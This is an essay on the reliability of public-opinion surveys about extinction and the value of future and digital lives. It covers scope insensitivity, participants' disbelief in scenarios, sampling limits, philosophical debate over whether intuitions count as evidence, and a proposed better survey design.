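Scope insensitivity is the tendency to respond weakly to the size of a problem. It matters here because the usual argument that extinction is uniquely bad rests on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Someone whose concern barely grows between a thousand lives and a trillion will miss most of that argument's force.

In the classic experiment, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, 1992) asked people at two shopping malls what they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds where migratory birds were dying. Different groups read that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group. Individual offers varied so much that the true difference in average offers between the smallest and largest cases could be anywhere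 from about −$21 to +$37. Even at the top of that range, saving a hundred times as many birds would have raised the average offer by less than half.

Exxon paid for this research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected a claim for damages based on a similar survey. It therefore had an interest in making such surveys look unreliable, although one of the researchers later wrote that the company put no pressure on them.

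Economists who defend these surveys reply that weak responses can be reasonable, because people have limited budgets and may care less about each additional bird once most of a population is safe. Results also differ between studies. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a reply to critics of the method, the economist Richard Carson counted more than 30 tests that compared separate groups, as the bird study did. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) lists 13 possible explanations for weak responses and says that many studies have found stronger responses. In its own data, people offered an average of 1,086 Norwegian kroner to prevent a small oil spill in the Arctic and 1,869 to prevent a very large one. Of the comparisons between the four sizes of spill, only this one was statistically significant.

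Studies of how people value human lives also give mixed results. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) found that people saw more benefit in saving 4,500 refugees from a camp of 11,000 than in saving the same number from a camp of 250,000. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original studies, with 4,799 people. Both attempts at one study reproduced the preference for saving a larger share of those at risk, but all three attempts at the other found the opposite preference.

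People may also judge by proportions without meaning to. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, asked 41 people at the University of Vienna how a charity should distribute its money. Most favoured giving aid in direct proportion to the number of victims. But when they chose between feeding 102 of 115 starving people and feeding 105 of 247, about two thirds chose the first, which helps three fewer people.

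This could affect Parfit's comparison, because Schubert and colleagues described the catastrophes only as percentages. To someone who thinks in shares of the present population, the first step is a loss of 80% and the second is a loss of 20%, and neither figure includes the lost future. However, Dickert and colleagues also point out that giving extra weight to proportions can be justified when a whole group's survival is at stake. Someone who reasons this way should be especially concerned about the last 20%.

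### Could numbness to numbers explain the answers about extinction?

We can estimate how strong scope insensitivity would have to be to produce the majority's answer. Dickert and colleagues describe a weakening response to numbers with this formula:

response = *X* × *N*^*b*

Here *N* is the number of lives at risk and *X* is the response to a single life. If *b* is 1, every life counts equally. The closer *b* gets to 0, the less the number of lives affects the response.

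One estimate of *b* for human lives comes from Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*. They asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several projects to save people from floods. On average, participants gave £13,175 to save one person in Britain and about £14,900 to save five. They gave about £76,000 to save 10,812 people, or £7.04 per person. The spending limit explains much of that £7.04, since it allowed at most £9.25 per person, but hardly anyone reached the limit when five lives were at stake.

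| Survey | Approximate *b* | Effect of 100 times as many lives |
|---|---|---|
| Birds in oil ponds | 0.02 | 1.1 times the response |
| People in British floods | 0.19 | 2.4 times the response |

Now suppose that someone counts future people as much as present ones, accepts Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives and is sure that humanity would recover from near-extinction. Extinction then costs about 10^16 lives and near-extinction costs 6.4 billion. The second step is worse if extinction is more than twice as bad as near-extinction:

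(10^16 / 6.4 billion)^*b* > 2

This is true whenever *b* is above about 0.05. A person as numb to numbers as the bird survey suggests would therefore choose the first step, even though she counts every future life, but one who responds to numbers as the imaginary ministers did would easily choose the second. If the ministers are the better guide, most people who choose the first step must have another reason, such as giving little or no weight to people who don't yet exist. The calculation extends the formula from thousands of lives to ten million billion, so it gives only a rough idea of what numbness could explain.

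It is difficult to get people to respond to scale. Coleman and colleagues adapted their question about a doomed city from a technique called unit asking, in which charities ask what people would give to help one person before asking about a group. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) reports four studies with 2,045 people in which unit asking produced a one-off increase in donations, with no evidence that people gave more to larger groups. People who answered the city question may likewise have lowered their figures without grasping how much larger the world is than a city.

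The same article reports a fifth study, in which 537 people did respond to the size of the group when asked to put a value on helping rather than say what they would donate. Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, repeated the original unit-asking experiment and found that people offered more for 20 children than for one, a difference the original had not found. Insensitivity to numbers therefore seems to depend a good deal on the question, so a survey about futures has to test for it.

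### When people don't believe the description

Anna, who would value a world of happy digital minds at 80 out of 100, might think there is only a 50% chance that such minds could be conscious. If she saw no value in a world of unconscious machines, her rating would fall to 40:

0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40

A researcher who took the description for granted would conclude that she sees half as much value in digital happiness as she really does.

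Doubts of this size are realistic. In the experiment that told participants that simulated humans could suffer exactly as much as biological ones, the average rating was 54 out of 100. Many people already doubt that such minds are possible before they read any description of them. When Dreksler and colleagues asked the American public how likely it was that AI would *never* have subjective experience, the median answer was 25% and the average was 37%. AI researchers were less sceptical, with a median of 10%.

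The effect on moral judgments could be larger than in Anna's arithmetic. Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration, and the public's median answer was 67%. Someone with that threshold who is only 50% confident that the minds in a description have subjective experience might give them no moral consideration.

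Few studies have measured disbelief and examined how much it changed the answers, but Lopes and Kipperberg's analysis of the Norwegian oil-spill survey did both. They found that the size of the spill had a larger effect on people's answers once they accounted for how likely people thought the promised protection was. The effect also grew when they excluded people whose answers to follow-up questions suggested that their responses were not valid.

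People's doubts about whether a plan will work can hide how much they value its goal. Suppose a man would pay 1,000 kroner for guaranteed protection from a small spill and 1,800 for guaranteed protection from a huge one. If he thinks the first plan has a 90% chance of working and the second a 50% chance, he may offer 900 for each. He then looks insensitive to the size of the spill, although he cares a good deal about it.

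Excluding everyone who doubts a scenario can also make the ratings less representative of the public's values, because people who readily accept that machines can be conscious may be fonder of machines. It is better to record each person's doubts, keep everyone in the sample, and report the results with and without the doubters.

Disbelief is a less serious problem for some comparisons between groups. Suppose one group reads about conscious machines and another about unconscious ones, and the first group is more willing to protect the machines it read about. Participants who thought that all machines were unconscious would have no reason to treat the two descriptions differently, so including them would probably make the difference between the groups smaller. Consciousness might therefore matter more to people than the result suggested.

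### Who answered

Most of the experiments on extinction used paid online panels in the United States and Britain. The 2024 AIMS survey gives the best indication of how much the choice of panel matters. In it, 66% of a nationally representative sample supported banning sentient AI, compared with 57% of people from Prolific. Coleman and colleagues used Prolific for all their American studies. If attitudes to extinction differ by a similar amount, the share of Americans who call extinction bad could be about nine points above or below the 66% to 69% they found.

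Small studies can be much less representative. Of the 25 people who played the minister, 12 said they would vote for the Green Party, and none reported having voted for Britain to leave the European Union. People with these politics may care more than most people do about the environment or foreigners.

A large sample doesn't correct for self-selection. Tegmark's web survey had 14,866 participants, enough for a margin of error of less than one percentage point in a random sample of the public. But these participants chose to take part, and we can't tell from their number how far they differ from everyone else.

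The range of countries is also narrow. China, with 143 participants, is the only non-Western country in the main surveys of extinction. Coleman and colleagues had expected Chinese participants to consider extinction less likely than Americans did, partly because they thought collectivist societies might worry less about technology. The Chinese median was higher, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers didn't predict the direction of this difference, so we shouldn't assume we know how people in India, Nigeria or Brazil would answer.

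Experiments suffer less from poor sampling than opinion polls do because they compare randomly assigned groups drawn from the same pool. Schubert and colleagues' exact percentages may not apply to Britain or the United States as a whole. But their description of a utopia had a large effect in all three of their samples, so that effect is unlikely to depend on who took part. It could still be absent in a culture with a very different view of the future.

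### Are intuitions evidence about value?

Even if a perfectly representative sample understood and believed every scenario, philosophers would disagree about what its answers prove.

Some philosophers treat moral judgments as evidence. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that we should test general principles against our considered judgments and revise both until they fit. Michael Huemer holds in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005) that it is reasonable to assume things are as they seem unless we have grounds for doubt. On views like these, if people still judge a world without freedom to be much worse after thinking carefully, we have some reason to believe it would be.

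But neither philosopher would accept every survey answer. Rawls set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are frightened, or when they stand to gain from one answer. The control group's answers about extinction look hesitant by this standard, since a short reminder more than doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. Every participant also has an interest in the answer when asked whether machines should replace humanity.

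Unfamiliarity is another reason for doubt. John Broome argues in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that we have no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers, because even the best philosophers can't intuitively grasp tens of billions of people. Huemer has made a similar argument about large populations, although he defends intuitions in general. This objection applies directly to judgments about trillions of future lives. It applies much less to the judgment that a single unfree or deluded life lacks something important, because people know what it is like to be controlled or deceived.

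Peter Singer, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), argues that many of our moral reactions are products of evolution and that we shouldn't build ethics on them. A preference for our own species is an obvious candidate, since natural selection could have produced it whether or not human lives are worth more than other lives. But it is hard to know which reactions to discount, because evolution presumably also shaped our dislike of pain, and few people conclude that pain isn't bad. Singer answers that some judgments, such as that five deaths are worse than one, seem to rest on reason rather than evolved feeling. His critics doubt that we can separate the two so neatly.

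Bernard Williams denied that partiality to humans is a bias. In *The Human Prejudice*, he argued that we have no standpoint outside human life from which to rank ourselves against other creatures. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better if they removed us, and thought it reasonable to ask which side a human who agreed with them was on. If Williams is right, a participant who rates a human future above an equally happy digital one is expressing a value that needs no further defence, but if value doesn't depend on who is judging, her answer may show only that she is loyal to humans.

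Other people think public preferences should count whatever their source, because the future belongs to the public as much as to philosophers. Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that when citizens disagree about justice, respect for them requires giving each an equal say. His argument is a good reason for governments to consult people before allowing anything that might replace them. But a majority can be mistaken about what is valuable even if everyone has a right to help decide.

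The right also becomes less clear when the decision mainly affects others. Ronald Dworkin distinguished preferences about one's own life from preferences about how other people should fare. He argued that if we count the second kind, some people do worse merely because others think less of them. Most preferences about the distant future are of the second kind, and the beings who would live in it, whether human or digital, can't be surveyed.

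### Would experts do better?

One response to the public's unstable answers is to rely on trained philosophers instead. Timothy Williamson has compared philosophy students to law students, who have to learn to apply general concepts to particular cases. Trained philosophers should also be better at distinguishing "bad" from "wrong" and at sticking to the terms of a thought experiment.

Experiments give reason to doubt these answers. In a 2015 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other academics different versions of well-known moral puzzles. The philosophers' answers changed with the wording and order of the cases as much as the other academics' did. Making participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce these effects, and neither did expertise in the puzzles. The philosophers in Löhr's study also ignored or added to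 parts of the experience machine story about as often as lay people did.

Expertise may not make people more sensitive to scale either. Dickert and colleagues cite evidence that knowing about a problem and being committed to solving it can reduce some biases, but not this insensitivity.

These results count against philosophers' quick verdicts more than against their arguments. When a philosopher develops an argument, she can notice that two of her judgments conflict, work out what each implies and publish her reasoning for others to criticize. Her first reaction to a case hasn't been through these checks. Experience can't correct it either. A chess player who misjudges a position can learn from losing, but nobody finds out by experience that they have misjudged the value of an empty universe.

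### A better survey

A more trustworthy survey would check what participants believe. After reading about a happy digital civilization, they would say how likely they thought it was that the minds were conscious and happy, and describe in their own words what they had pictured. This needn't be difficult. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler showed participants 200 headlines based on real events, and none reported disbelieving them. Fewer people will believe in digital minds, so surveys about them have good reason to include this check.

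The researchers would also vary the number of lives between groups, describing futures with, for example, a billion, a trillion or 10^16. Lopes and Kipperberg mention research in which people responded more clearly to scale when they learned about all the options before valuing any of them. Participants could therefore see all the futures first, even if each rated only one.

People would then need more than a compulsory pause to deliberate, since a pause didn't help Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants. One group could read the best arguments on both sides, discuss them with people who disagree and give reasons for their answers. A second group could spend the same time discussing something unrelated. If only the first group changed its answers, the researchers could attribute the change to the arguments and discussion. They would have to give the case for present victims as much attention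 as the case for future generations, so that participants couldn't guess which answer the researchers preferred.

Finally, the researchers would ask the same people again several months later, with some of the wording changed. If half the sample finds extinction uniquely bad in January and half does in June, the same people may have given the same answers both times, or everyone may have answered at random. If everyone answered at random, about half the participants would have switched sides by June, and the 50% figure wouldn't represent anybody's settled view.
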